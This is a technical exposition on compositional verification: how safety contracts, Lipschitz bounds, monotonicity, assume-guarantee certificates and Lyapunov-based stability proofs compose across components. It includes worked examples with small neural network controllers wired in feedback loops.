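A loss can express a safety requirement. For the aircraft controllers, let the penalty be 0 if the aircraft turns right (y > 0) and 1 otherwise. For every x > 0, the penalty pulled back along the safe controller is 0, and the penalty pulled back along the unsafe one is 1. A controller satisfies the contract "if x > 0 then y > 0" exactly when its pulled-back penalty is 0 for every x > 0. However, this penalty would be useless for gradient descent because its slope is zero everywhere except at y = 0, where it is undefined.

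When components behave randomly, the pulled-back loss at x can be defined as the average loss of the random output. Pulling back through two components in turn then gives the same result as pulling back through their composite. However, a probability threshold that each component meets may not hold for the composite. Suppose that, from x, f reaches M with probability 0.9, and that g reaches Q with probability 0.9 from every point of M and never from anywhere else. Each component meets a contract of the form "with probability at least 0.9", but the composite reaches Q from x with probability only 0.81.

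*Higher-Order Weakest Precondition Transformers via a CPS Transformation* (2023) recounts a necessary and sufficient condition for weakest preconditions to compose. The rule that extends predicates on values to predicates on random or otherwise effectful outcomes must preserve pullbacks and be compatible in the same sense with doing nothing and with doing one random step after another. Averages satisfy this condition, but the 0.9 threshold does not. One direction is enough for soundness alone, and Li and colleagues require only that whatever satisfies the two-step precondition also satisfies the precondition of the composite.

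### Lipschitz bounds and monotonicity compose

Some properties describe a function by itself, without a separate precondition and postcondition. Such a property composes if identity functions have it and g∘f has it whenever f and g do. The functions with the property then form a category.

Being 1-Lipschitz, which means never increasing the distance between two inputs, passes this test:

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖.

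A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, and for ReLU it is 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with built-in robustness guarantees, reports that stacking 1-Lipschitz layers is by far the most common design.

A Lipschitz bound gives robustness directly. The program that labels x "large" when N(x) > 0.5 has a margin of 0.3 at x = 0.8, since N(0.8) = 0.8. Because N is 1-Lipschitz, the label is robust for every ε below 0.3. Multiplying the largest singular values of N's two weight matrices, both √2, gives a Lipschitz bound of 2, which guarantees robustness only for ε below 0.15. Composing 1-Lipschitz maps always gives a 1-Lipschitz map, but N is 1-Lipschitz even though neither of its weight matrices is.

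Monotonicity composes too. A function is monotone if raising any input never lowers an output. If f and g are monotone and x ≤ y, then f(x) ≤ f(y), so g(f(x)) ≤ g(f(y)). A layer is monotone if its weights are non-negative and its activation function never decreases. For a monotone network with one output, checking a box of inputs takes two evaluations, because the smallest and largest outputs occur at the lowest and highest corners of the box.

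Non-negative weights can limit what a network can compute. With ReLU activations, such a network is always convex, so it cannot approximate a monotone function that levels off, such as min(x, 1). *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) proves that four layers are enough to approximate any monotone function if the activations alternate between ReLU and its mirror image min(z, 0). The networks in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) instead take maxima of weighted sums with non-negative weights, pass each maximum through a monotone subnetwork and output the minimum of the results. Every part is monotone, so the network is too. These networks can approximate any continuous monotone function with bounded partial derivatives on a box.

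Lipschitz bounds and monotonicity are still contracts, but they apply to pairs of inputs. Monotonicity is a Hoare triple for two copies of f run side by side, with precondition x ≤ y and postcondition f(x) ≤ f(y). For a 1-Lipschitz function, the precondition is ‖x − y‖ ≤ δ and the postcondition is ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ δ, for every δ.

### Accuracy does not compose

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a component gives the correct answer, so it depends on how often each input occurs. In a chain, the preceding component determines those frequencies.

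As an extreme case, suppose we replace the second layer of N with a component that returns u + v when both entries are positive and 5 otherwise. This component is correct with probability one on pairs drawn uniformly from the unit square. The first layer is correct on every input, but for each input at least one of its outputs is zero, so the composite returns 5 for every x in [−1, 1] and has accuracy zero.

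Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, measured a milder version in a driving system. One model estimates the disparity between two camera images, which determines depth, and other models use the result to detect cars and pedestrians. A change to the first model's training reduced its disparity error from 1.28 to 1.21. The average precision of a car detector retrained on the new estimates still fell from 39.91 to 38.75, probably because the estimates were better for nearby points but worse for distant ones, where most of the cars were. A pedestrian detector's average precision fell from 34.42 to 27.64. When Wu and colleagues trained it only on pedestrians within 20 metres, the same change improved its precision from 30.53 to 34.20. They think learned models rarely behave like software modules because the models lack an explicit specification of what they do.

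The error rates of the components bound the error rate of the whole if each is measured on the queries that component actually receives. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves this for models that train on answers assembled from their own answers to subproblems. If the rule for combining answers is valid and no error cancels another, the error rate of the whole lies between the largest component error rate and the sum of them all. Ten components with 90% accuracy each can therefore give any overall accuracy from 0 to 90%. The overall accuracy is 90% only if they all fail on the same problems, and about 35% if their errors are independent. Changing one component alters the queries that later components receive, so every later component needs new measurements.

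An invalid combination rule can produce errors even when every component is correct. Shin and colleagues give the example of adding 1160 and 2245 in blocks of two digits. The block sums 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105 are correct, but writing them next to each other gives 33105 instead of 3405, because the contracts for the blocks don't include the carry.

A worst-case version of accuracy composes properly. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, give the bound

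eₖ ≤ εₖ + Lₖ · eₖ₋₁,

where εₖ bounds the error of stage k on every input, Lₖ is the stage's Lipschitz constant and eₖ is the accumulated error. If three stages each have error at most 0.01 and Lipschitz constant 2, the accumulated bounds are 0.01, 0.03 and 0.07. The price is that someone has to prove a bound for all inputs, including those that a test set misses.

### Programs that call other programs

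The contracts so far connect functions in a chain. Programs also call each other, often several times, and use earlier results to choose later calls. *Compositional Program Verification with Polynomial Functors in Dependent Type Theory* (Aberlé, 2026) builds a theory of contracts for such programs, with lenses as the simplest case.

An interface consists of a type A of inputs and, for each input a, a type B(a) of possible answers. Aberlé represents it as a polynomial functor, a sum with one term y^B(a) for each input a. For example, a memory cell that stores one bit accepts the inputs "read", "write 0" and "write 1". Reading has two possible answers and each write has one, an acknowledgement, so the polynomial is y² + y + y, or y² + 2y.

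A lens from an interface (A, B) to an interface (C, D) has a forward map f from A to C and a backward map that takes a question a in A and an answer in D(f(a)) and returns an answer in B(a). It describes a program that answers a question by calling another program once. For instance, a program for |x| can call a program for the maximum with the pair (x, −x) and return the answer. Lenses used in training have the same form, but here the backward map carries an answer instead of a gradient, and the answer's type may depend on the question.

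Most programs make either no calls or more than one. Aberlé therefore defines an implementation of p from q as a function that assigns to each input of p a tree of calls to q. Each branch corresponds to a possible answer, and each leaf holds a final result. For example, the network N calls ReLU with x and receives u, calls ReLU with −x and receives v, then returns u + v. Implementations compose by replacing every call with the tree of the program that answers it.

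An interface's specification consists of a precondition on each input and a postcondition on each answer. The postcondition may refer to the input. Aberlé calls this pair a dependent polynomial and compares it to a Hoare triple. A verified implementation comes with a proof that the program meets its specification, assuming that the programs it calls meet theirs.

For N, suppose the ReLU specification guarantees that the output r for an input z is at least 0, at least z, and equal to either 0 or z. Then u + v = |x|, so N(x) ≤ 1 on [−1, 1]. If the specification guarantees only that r lies between 0 and |z|, the same reasoning gives N(x) ≤ 2.

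Aberlé's main result, Theorem 5.3, applies to wiring diagrams, which show which program answers the calls of which other program. If every program in the diagram has an implementation, a specification and a verification, then the composite program has a verification for the outer specification. The proof follows the diagram, replacing each assumption about a call with the proof for the program that answers that call. The diagrams are trees of dependencies, so the theorem does not cover feedback loops, in which each component's assumption depends on the other's guarantee.

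The theory also covers programs with memory. A Mealy machine takes an input and returns an answer and its next state. If a program is verified relative to the interface it calls, and a Mealy machine provides that interface correctly at every step, the two together form a verified machine.

From these constructions Aberlé extracts a general definition of a compositional verification framework. In plain words, it has three parts:

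1. There is a category of interfaces whose arrows are implementations, and each interface has a set of systems that provide it. An implementation of p from q turns every system for q into a system for p.
2. There is a category of specifications, each of which has a set of verified systems. A functor forgets the specification and keeps the interface.
3. Forgetting the proof of a verified system leaves an ordinary system. It makes no difference whether one forgets the proof before or after composing.

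Interfaces, specifications and systems must also combine side by side. The functor in the second part plays the same role as the one that forgets predicates, but the definition does not require it to be a fibration. Verified parts therefore compose even when weakest preconditions do not exist. In Aberlé's main example, programs also carry proofs as data, so one program can have several proofs of the same specification.

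More than one side-by-side operation is possible. Replacing the basic one with a parallel version lets a program call two others at once. Specifications can then relate the inputs and answers of both, so they can express monotonicity or require that one component's output reveal nothing about another's input.

Most work of this kind has developed the mathematics without implementing it. Bakirtzis and Topcu (2022), in *AlgebraicSystems*, proposed software for the categorical verification of autonomous systems and described advances to that point as "predominantly theoretical". Aberlé, however, has formalised the framework in Agda, a programming language whose type checker also checks proofs. The verified examples are small. One is a general program that processes a list element by element, with a proof by induction that the user completes by verifying an initial case and a single step. Aberlé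 uses it to verify a program that appends one list to another. Another example is a machine that outputs the Fibonacci numbers.

The Agda code contains no neural networks. Machine learning models appear only in the paper's conclusion, as an example of opaque components for which interface guarantees would be valuable. Applying Theorem 5.3 to a trained network would require a specification for each block and a proof that the block's weights satisfy it, neither of which the theorem provides.

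## Assumptions and guarantees for components wired in a loop

Aberlé's theorem covers programs whose calls to each other form a tree, but a controller and the process it steers form a loop, so each component's guarantee depends on the other's. The process stays safe only if the controller's commands stay within limits, and the commands stay within limits only if the process is in a state the controller can handle.

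*Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) uses lenses to describe components wired in a loop. It builds on assume-guarantee reasoning, a method Amir Pnueli formulated in 1985 for verifying components by their contracts.

A simple assume-guarantee rule says that if M₁ has property P in every environment that behaves as A describes, and M₂ always behaves as A describes, then M₁ and M₂ running together have property P. As *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) explains, the rule is sound, and it is trivially complete because A may be a full description of M₂. A useful A is much smaller than M₂ and difficult to find by hand. The rule also requires M₂ to guarantee A without any assumption of its own, which a controller in a loop can rarely do.

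### Machines and wiring diagrams as lenses

A Moore machine has a set S of states, a set O of outputs, a set I of inputs and two functions:

- a readout v: S → O, which gives the output in the current state
- an update u: S × I → S, which gives the next state

The readout does not take the input, so an input can affect the output only from the next step on. The Mealy machines in Aberlé's theory have no such delay.

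A Moore machine is a lens from (S, S) to (O, I), where the pair (O, I) is the machine's interface. Its forward map is the readout. Its backward map is the update, which takes an input from the environment instead of a gradient and returns a new state.

Corfield (2025), in *Safeguarding via category-theoretic systems theory*, gives the example of a machine that tracks whether it has received an even or an odd number of ones. Its state is 0 or 1. An input of 1 flips the state, an input of 0 leaves it unchanged, and the output is the state.

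*Algebras of Open Dynamical Systems on the Operad of Wiring Diagrams* (Vagner, Spivak and Lerman, 2014) uses diagrams to show which machines' outputs feed which inputs. Each diagram consists of boxes whose ports are connected by wires, all inside an outer box. The outer box also has ports, so an assembled system can serve as one box in a larger diagram. Wires transmit their contents instantly. The main example has a loop in which two tanks of salt water feed each other, one at 3 gallons a minute and the other at 1.5.

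A wiring diagram is also a lens. If the inner boxes together have the interface (O₁, I₁) and the outer box has (O₂, I₂), the lens consists of two maps:

- w: O₁ → O₂ determines what the outer box outputs.
- w♯: O₁ × I₂ → I₁ computes the inner boxes' inputs from their current outputs and the outer input.

Coupling machines takes two steps. First, placing them side by side gives one machine whose states, inputs and outputs are tuples. Then, composing this machine with the wiring lens gives the readout w(v(s)) and the update u(s, w♯(v(s), a)). The system reads all outputs, computes all inputs from them and a, and then updates all states at once.

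Suppose two parity counters have states b₁ and b₂, the outer input a goes to the first counter, and the first counter's output goes to the second. The backward map is then w♯((b₁, b₂), a) = (a, b₁). If a is 1 at every step, (b₁, b₂) cycles through (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so b₁ and b₂ are the ones and twos digits of a binary count.

*Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025) presents the result as a counter modulo 4, but it counts correctly only while the input is 1. When the input is 0, the second counter still flips whenever b₁ = 1, so (1, 0) moves to (1, 1) instead of staying where it is. The backward map (a, a·b₁) corrects this by sending a carry only when the input is 1. This map multiplies values as well as connecting ports, which is permitted because the theory allows any function here.

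### Certified parts in a certified wiring

Let φ be a predicate that holds for the safe states of a machine, α an assumption about its inputs and γ a guarantee about its outputs. A certificate consists of two implications, one for each map of the lens. Capucci and Myers require implications of the same form for a wiring diagram, with α₁ and γ₁ for the inner boxes and α₂ and γ₂ for the outer one:

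| | Machine | Wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Forward condition | φ(s) ⇒ γ(v(s)) | γ₁(o) ⇒ γ₂(w(o)) |
| Backward condition | φ(s) and α(a) ⇒ φ(u(s, a)) | γ₁(o) and α₂(a) ⇒ α₁(w♯(o, a)) |

For a machine, the conditions mean that a safe state produces a good output and that a good input leads from a safe state to a safe state. For a wiring diagram, the inner guarantees must imply the outer guarantee, and the inner guarantees and the outer assumption together must imply the inner assumptions.

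In the category of sets with predicates described in the previous section, v is an arrow from (S, φ) to (O, γ), and u is an arrow from S × I, with the predicate "φ and α", to (S, φ). A certified Moore machine is therefore a Moore machine in that category.

Verification researchers call a predicate like φ an inductive invariant. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) uses very similar conditions without category theory and also requires the invariant to hold in every initial state.

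COMP is the rule that certified machines in a certified wiring diagram form a certified machine. To prove it, let φ now be the predicate that every machine is in a safe state, and let γ₁ combine the machines' guarantees and α₁ their assumptions. Suppose φ(s) and α₂(a) hold.

1. By the machines' forward conditions, γ₁(v(s)) holds.
2. By the wiring's backward condition, α₁(w♯(v(s), a)) holds.
3. By the machines' backward conditions, φ(u(s, w♯(v(s), a))) holds, so the next state is safe.

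The wiring's forward condition also ensures that γ₁(v(s)) implies the outer guarantee, γ₂(w(v(s))). By induction, the whole system therefore stays safe at all times if every machine starts in a safe state and every outer input satisfies α₂. The proof uses nothing about the machines except their certificates, so an engineer who replaces one machine has to check only that the new one has a certificate for the same assumption and guarantee.

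The cascade diagram shows what the wiring conditions involve. An outer input a goes to both of two machines, and the first machine also sends a value m to the second. The conditions reduce to three implications:

- The outer assumption about a implies the first machine's assumption about a.
- The first machine's guarantee and the outer assumption imply the second machine's assumption about m and a.
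- The two machines' guarantees imply the outer guarantee.

As a numerical example, suppose the first machine updates its state s₁ to 0.5s₁ + 0.25a and outputs m = s₁, and the second updates its state s₂ to 0.5s₂ + 0.5m + 0.25a. If |a| ≤ 1, the first machine preserves |s₁| ≤ 0.5, because 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If also |m| ≤ 0.5, the second preserves |s₂| ≤ 1, because 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1. All three implications hold under the outer assumption |a| ≤ 1. Under the weaker assumption |a| ≤ 2, the two implications about inputs fail at the wires that carry a.

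COMP is sound but not complete. Its φ is a conjunction of predicates on separate machines, so it cannot relate one machine's state to another's. For example, if two machines each store one bit and flip it at every step, bits that start equal stay equal. But any predicate on a single bit that holds at the start and after every flip must allow both 0 and 1, so the conjunction of two such predicates also allows unequal bits. Separate ranges for the two neurons of N lost information in the same way. Treating the two machines as one component solves the problem but makes the proof larger. *Compositional circular assume-guarantee rules cannot be sound and complete* (Maier, 2003) proves a general limit of this kind for rules that meet its definition of "compositional".

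### A neural network in the loop

Capucci and Myers do not apply their theory to neural networks, so this example is not theirs. A process takes a command c as input and outputs its state, a number s. At each step, it updates s to 0.5s + c. The process is safe when |s| ≤ 1, and the assumption on its input is |c| ≤ 0.5. These predicates certify the process because they imply |0.5s + c| ≤ 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the next state is also safe.

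A feed-forward network M chooses the command c = M(s). M has no state, so it can go in the backward map of the wiring lens. The outer box has no input that matters, and it outputs s. The wiring's forward condition is trivial, and its backward condition becomes:

|s| ≤ 1 implies |M(s)| ≤ 0.5.

This is a standard question for a neural network verifier, with P = [−1, 1] as the set of inputs and Q = [−0.5, 0.5] as the set of allowed outputs. If the answer is yes, COMP certifies the loop s ↦ 0.5s + M(s), and every run that starts in [−1, 1] stays there.

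For instance, let M(s) = 0.5 − N(s), where N is the running example that computes |s|. M is N with the second layer's weights set to −1 and −1 and its bias set to 0.5. N maps [−1, 1] to [0, 1], so M maps it to [−0.5, 0.5] and the condition holds. A run from 1 continues with 0, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.375 and approaches ⅓. A run from −1 stays at −1, so a safe loop need not always settle at the same state. The certificate does not cover starting points outside [−1, 1]. A run from −1.1 goes to −1.15, then −1.225, and keeps moving away from the interval.

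The answer also depends on the verifier's precision. A verifier that uses separate ranges for the two neurons gets only N(s) ≤ 2, so it can prove only M(s) ≥ −1.5 and fails to certify this loop, although the loop is safe.

The certificate requires checking one pass through M rather than infinitely many steps. Bournez and colleagues proved that safety over infinitely many steps is undecidable for ReLU blocks in a loop. The certificate doesn't contradict this result, because someone has to supply φ. The result also implies that some safe loops have no suitable φ built from finitely many linear constraints with rational coefficients. If every safe loop had one, a program could try all such predicates in turn while checking whether the loop can reach the forbidden set in one step, two steps and so on. One of the two searches would always succeed, so safety would be decidable.

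A contract can also reject a good controller. The network M(s) = −s gives the loop s ↦ −0.5s, which is safe and approaches 0, but |M(s)| reaches 1, violating the assumption |c| ≤ 0.5. This assumption is too strict because it applies the same bound to the command in every state.

In the general form of the theory, an assumption may depend on the current output o as well as the input, provided that it implies the guarantee γ(o). For this process, the assumption can be that |o| ≤ 1 and |0.5o + c| ≤ 1. The verifier then has to check whether |s| ≤ 1 implies |0.5s + M(s)| ≤ 1, which holds for M(s) = −s. This check requires considering the process and the network together, which is easy when the process is linear but loses part of the benefit of dividing the problem.

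### Why the argument is not circular

The dependence between the two components is easier to see if the controller has memory. Suppose it stores its current command c, sends c to the process, and replaces c with M(s) at each step. The process and the controller are now both Moore machines. The process guarantees |s| ≤ 1 assuming |c| ≤ 0.5, and the controller guarantees |c| ≤ 0.5 assuming |s| ≤ 1, so each guarantee seems to require that the other be established first.

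The proof is not circular because each guarantee depends only on what held one step earlier. If |s| ≤ 1 and |c| ≤ 0.5 hold at one step, then 0.5s + c lies in [−1, 1] and M(s) lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so both bounds hold at the next step. By induction, both bounds hold at every step if the starting values satisfy them.

Without states, the same reasoning can lead to a false conclusion. Let f(y) = y and g(x) = x, and connect them so that x = f(y) and y = g(x). Each function meets the contract "if the input lies in [−1, 1], so does the output". Using each guarantee to prove the other would give |x| ≤ 1 and |y| ≤ 1, yet x = y = 7 satisfies both equations. The reasoning fails because there is no earlier step at which either bound already held.

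Moore machines exclude this case because their outputs depend only on their states. The backward map of the wiring computes inputs from outputs that are already fixed, so no value can depend on itself within a single step. If one of the two functions stores its value before passing it on, the pair forms a valid loop. The loop's value stays in [−1, 1] if it starts there, and a starting value of 7 violates the condition on initial states.

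Some verification tools enforce a similar restriction. One is SMV, which checks models of systems against specifications. According to *Circular assignments* (2002), a page in the SMV manual, a cycle of assignments without delay, such as x := y together with y := x, is an error. SMV rejects such a cycle even in a program that is equivalent to one without it.

Circular rules for Moore machines predate the description of these machines in terms of lenses. In 2001, *Foundations for Circular Compositional Reasoning* derived such a rule from a general rule for properties defined by fixed points. Capucci and Myers acknowledge earlier work on Moore machines but know of none that uses category theory.

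### Certificates from simpler models

Engineers often analyse a simplified model instead of the full system. The rule SUBST gives a condition under which a certificate for the simple model also covers the detailed one. Let (S, v, u) be the detailed machine and (S₀, v₀, u₀) the simple one. A map between them consists of a function σ: S → S₀ on states, a function f: O → O₀ on outputs and a function f♯: O × I → I₀ that translates inputs. These must satisfy two equations:

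- v₀(σ(s)) = f(v(s))
- u₀(σ(s), f♯(v(s), a)) = σ(u(s, a))

The second equation means that simplifying the state and then taking a step gives the same result as taking the step and then simplifying.

Suppose φ₀, α₀ and γ₀ certify the simple machine. Then SUBST certifies the detailed machine with φ₀(σ(s)) as the safety predicate, γ₀(f(o)) as the guarantee and α₀(f(o), f♯(o, a)) as the assumption. If φ₀(σ(s)) and the assumption hold, the simple machine's certificate shows that the simple machine's next state satisfies φ₀. By the second equation, that state is σ(u(s, a)), so the detailed machine's next state is safe. The first equation gives the guarantee in the same way. The translated assumption can depend on o even if α₀ does not depend on its first argument, which is why the theory allows assumptions about both o and a.

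For example, suppose a detailed model of the process splits s into two parts, with p ↦ 0.5p + c and q ↦ 0.5q, and outputs p + q. The map σ(p, q) = p + q satisfies both equations, because the sum changes exactly as s does. The certificate for the simple process and everything proved about M therefore carry over to the detailed model. But the certificate bounds only the sum, so the state p = 100, q = −100 counts as safe. The equations must hold exactly. If the second update were q ↦ 0.6q, σ would not satisfy them, because the next sum would no longer depend only on the current sum and the command.

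SUBST also applies to single runs of a machine. A clock is a Moore machine whose states are the natural numbers and whose update takes n to n + 1. *Clock systems for stochastic and non-deterministic categorical systems theories* (Lynch, Myers and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the maps from this clock to a deterministic machine are exactly the machine's trajectories, meaning its sequences of states, inputs and outputs. Applying SUBST to such a map gives the inductive step used above, that if the state at time n is safe and the assumption holds at time n, then the state at time n + 1 is safe.

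### Two kinds of arrow

COMP joins machines and SUBST compares them. A double category has a separate kind of arrow for each purpose. In the double category for Moore machines, the loose arrows are wiring lenses and the tight arrows are maps between interfaces. Squares record which maps are compatible with which wirings. Corfield associates the loose direction with composition and the tight direction with behaviour.

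Libkind and Myers call their framework the double operadic theory of systems. An operad is a collection of operations that each combine several parts into one. Earlier work used operads to describe wiring but left out maps between systems, and a later extension allowed maps only between systems with the same interface. This is too restrictive even for trajectories, which are maps from a clock to a machine, because the clock has only one possible input and the machine may have many.

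In this framework, wirings act on machines, and compatible maps between wirings act on maps between machines. If each component of a loop has a simpler model, and the maps to these models are compatible with the wiring, then wiring the simpler models together gives a simpler model of the whole loop. An engineer can certify the simpler loop with COMP and transfer the certificate to the detailed loop with SUBST.

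Libkind and Myers listed assume-guarantee reasoning as future work, and Myers (2025) presented an early version in the talk *A double operadic approach to assume-guarantee reasoning*. Capucci and Myers then proved that certified machines form a fibration over ordinary machines, as specifications did over programs in the previous section. We can therefore pull a certificate back along any map of machines, and pulling back is compatible with wiring.

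### Machines that behave randomly

So far, the update has returned a single next state. A tangency is a choice of what it returns instead. It consists of three things:

- a category of spaces for states and outputs
- a fibration that places families of inputs over each space of outputs, so that the available inputs may depend on the current output
- a rule T that assigns to each state the changes that are possible there

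For an ordinary Moore machine, a change is just a next state. Other choices of T give other kinds of machine. A certificate then needs a way to turn the predicate φ on states into a predicate on changes:

| Kind of machine | What the update returns | A condition on the update |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | One next state | It satisfies φ |
| Nondeterministic | A set of possible next states | All of them satisfy φ |
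| Stochastic | A probability distribution over next states | φ holds with probability one |

T can also return velocities, which gives differential equations. For these, Capucci and Myers prove stability with numerical inequalities in place of implications.

The condition on changes has to be compatible with parallel composition. A probability threshold fails this requirement, as it did for sequential composition. The guarantee it gives also weakens over time. A machine that stays safe with probability 0.99 at each step has about a 37% chance of staying safe for 100 steps. Requiring probability one avoids both problems, but rules out any process with even a small chance of failure. Outside category theory, *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) gives a circular assume-guarantee rule for probabilistic systems.

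Trajectories are harder to define for random machines than for deterministic ones, because a map from the ordinary clock captures a run only if each next state is certain. Wang (2025), in *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory*, points out that a trajectory should give the joint distribution of the states at different times, not just a separate distribution for each time. For example, suppose a fair coin toss determines a machine's initial state and the machine then stays in that state. Its state at each later time has the same distribution as a fresh coin toss, but its states at different times are always equal.

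Wang keeps the update deterministic and moves the randomness into an extra parameter. The trajectory of a composite system is then found by joining the components' trajectories, assuming conditional independence. Lynch and colleagues instead change the clock so that it produces a growing stream of random seeds. Maps from this clock capture the classical notion of behaviour for a stochastic machine, and a similar clock works for nondeterministic machines. These results define the runs of such machines but do not certify that a run is safe.

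### Properties and tools still to come

COMP and SUBST concern predicates on states, so they can show that a system never enters a dangerous state, but not that an aircraft eventually reaches its destination. Capucci and Myers plan to extend the theory to properties of whole runs, such as eventually reaching a destination, by coupling the system to an automaton that tracks the property and then looking for a certificate for the pair. They also want to develop the stochastic examples further.

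They leave practical implementations to future work as well. The rules give a way to check a certificate once φ, α and γ have been proposed for each component, but no way to find them. Simple arithmetic is enough to find them for the process above. A process with many interacting variables may need a complicated φ, and the assumption about the commands then has to be weak enough for the network to satisfy and strong enough to keep the process safe.

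*Hyperdoctrines in DOTS* (Nachmany, August 2026), a talk on the double operadic theory, proposes a formal logic for stating properties of systems. One example is the property that a machine has a state that a given input leaves unchanged. A next step Nachmany lists is to give a set of certificates for specific Moore machines and show that each certificate holds exactly when the machine has the desired property.

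## Stability certificates that compose with numbers attached

The certificates in the previous section can prove that a system stays within limits but not that it settles down. For systems described by differential equations, Capucci and Myers therefore replace predicates with functions that return numbers.

### Energy functions and inputs

An equilibrium is a state that a system never leaves once it is there. It is stable if every run that starts near it stays near it. Checking this directly would mean solving the equations for every nearby starting point. Mattenet and Jungers (2023) recount in *A categorical view on the converse Lyapunov theorem* how Lyapunov found a way to avoid this in 1892. His method is to find a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else and never increases as the system moves, much like the energy of a pendulum with friction.

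For x′ = −2x, where ′ is the time derivative, V = x²/2 is a Lyapunov function, because V′ = x · x′ = −2x² is never positive. Checking this does not require solving the equation. Since V′ = −4V, V shrinks to zero and x approaches the equilibrium at 0.

A component also has inputs, and x₁′ = −2x₁ + a cannot settle at zero while the input a keeps pushing it away. Input-to-state stability (ISS), which Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989, requires that the effect of the starting point fade and that the size of the input limit the remaining deviation. This component satisfies

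|x₁(t)| ≤ |x₁(0)| · e^(−2t) + ½ · (largest |a|).

The general definition allows increasing functions of both terms, so a nonlinear change of variables preserves the property. A system can be stable without input and still not be ISS. For example, x′ = −x + ax settles when the input a is 0 but grows without limit when a = 2.

ISS has its own Lyapunov inequality:

φ′ + κ(φ) ≤ α(a).

Here φ is the energy, α(a) is a non-negative function of the input, and κ is a strictly increasing, unbounded function with κ(0) = 0. The energy has to fall when it is large compared with the input. For x₁, let φ = x₁²/2 and κ(φ) = φ. The left side is then −1.5x₁² + ax₁, which is at most a²/6 for every x₁, so α(a) = a²/6 is the tightest choice. A larger function, such as a²/2, is also valid.

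### From implications to inequalities

In the quantitative theory, zero plays the role of "true", and larger numbers mean a larger departure from the equilibrium. Let α and γ be the assumption and guarantee of the inner boxes of a wiring diagram, and β and δ those of the outer box. The rules for certified wiring change as follows:

| | With predicates | With energies |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on a state | φ is true or false | φ ≥ 0, and φ = 0 only at the equilibrium |
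| Two conditions together | φ₁ and φ₂ | φ₁ + φ₂ |
| Forward condition | γ(o) ⇒ δ(w(o)) | γ(o) ≥ δ(w(o)) |
| Backward condition | γ(o) and β(a) ⇒ α(w♯(o, a)) | κ(γ(o)) + β(a) ≥ α(w♯(o, a)) |

The function κ in the last row is the slack. It is either zero or a strictly increasing, unbounded function that starts at zero. A component can have slack too. With slack λ, its certificate consists of the inequalities φ(x) ≥ γ(v(x)) and

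φ′ + φ ≤ α(a) + λ(φ).

Slacks add when lenses compose. Suppose a second wiring, with slack μ, puts the outer box inside a larger box whose assumption is ζ. The two backward conditions are ζ + μ(δ) ≥ β and β + κ(γ) ≥ α. Since γ ≥ δ and μ never decreases, μ(γ) ≥ μ(δ). Combining these gives ζ + (κ + μ)(γ) ≥ α, which is the backward condition for the composite with slack κ + μ.

The total slack measures how much of the energy's decay the connections use up. If the whole system has slack λ, its certificate becomes

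φ′ + (φ − λ(φ)) ≤ α(a).

This is the Lyapunov inequality for ISS only if r − λ(r) is strictly increasing and unbounded. If λ(r) = r, the bracket vanishes and the inequality becomes φ′ ≤ α(a). The system x′ = 0 also satisfies this, but it never returns to zero after a disturbance. Capucci and Myers therefore require checking that enough decay remains after composition. The outer assumption must also depend only on the input.

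The rule can overestimate the slack needed because it adds slacks even when components run side by side without interacting. Ten independent components, each with slack r/10, have a total slack of r, so the rule cannot certify them together. Yet adding their ten inequalities directly shows that slack r/10 is enough for the whole group.

Velocities cause another difficulty, because φ need not change faster than ψ even if φ ≥ ψ everywhere. Capucci and Myers therefore compare the energies first, and compare their rates of change only where the energies are equal. At such a point φ − ψ has its minimum, so the rates agree. For ordinary Moore machines, they obtain certificates as lenses in a category of predicates, but this ordering and the slack prevent that here. They instead construct a separate double category and show that it still supports both COMP and SUBST.

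SUBST, which transfers a certificate from a simple model to a detailed one, now needs a map that sends only the equilibrium to the equilibrium. Otherwise the transferred energy would be zero at other states too. The map σ(p, q) = p + q from the previous section also sends (100, −100) to 0, so it cannot transfer a stability certificate.

### A cascade whose proof depends on scaling

Consider two components in sequence:

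- x₁′ = −2x₁ + a, with output m = x₁
- x₂′ = −2x₂ + m, with output x₂

Let α₁(a) and α₂(m) be their assumptions and γ₁ and γ₂ their guarantees. With α₁ as the outer assumption, the backward condition for the wiring is

α₁(a) + κ(γ₁(m) + γ₂(x₂)) ≥ α₁(a) + α₂(m).

The terms α₁(a) cancel, so κ(γ₁(m)) ≥ α₂(m) is sufficient. The guarantee of the component sending m has to bound the assumption of the component receiving it. Capucci and Myers print α₁ instead of α₂ in this condition, apparently by mistake, since α₁ applies to the input a, not to m. Without slack, the condition would require α₂(m) to be zero, so m could not influence x₂.

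Now take the energies x₁²/2 and x₂²/2, so that γ₁(m) = m²/2. To find an assumption for x₂, an engineer might use the standard estimate m·x₂ ≤ m²/2 + x₂²/2. This gives φ₂′ + φ₂ ≤ m²/2 − x₂², so α₂(m) = m²/2 is valid. The slack κ must then satisfy κ(m²/2) ≥ m²/2, so it is at least the identity and the proof fails.

The system is nevertheless stable. When a = 0, the derivative of the total energy φ = x₁²/2 + x₂²/2 is −2x₁² − 2x₂² + x₁x₂, which is at most −3φ. Checking the whole system directly with the same energy therefore proves stability, so the failure comes from the separate estimates.

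Doubling the energy of the first component to x₁² repairs the proof. Its guarantee becomes m², so the slack only has to satisfy κ(m²) ≥ m²/2, and κ(r) = r/2 is enough. A tighter assumption for x₂ works too, but not if the connection is stronger:

| Equation for x₂ | First energy | Assumption on m | Slack needed | Proof succeeds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂′ = −2x₂ + m | x₁²/2 | m²/2 | r | No |
| x₂′ = −2x₂ + m | x₁² | m²/2 | r/2 | Yes |
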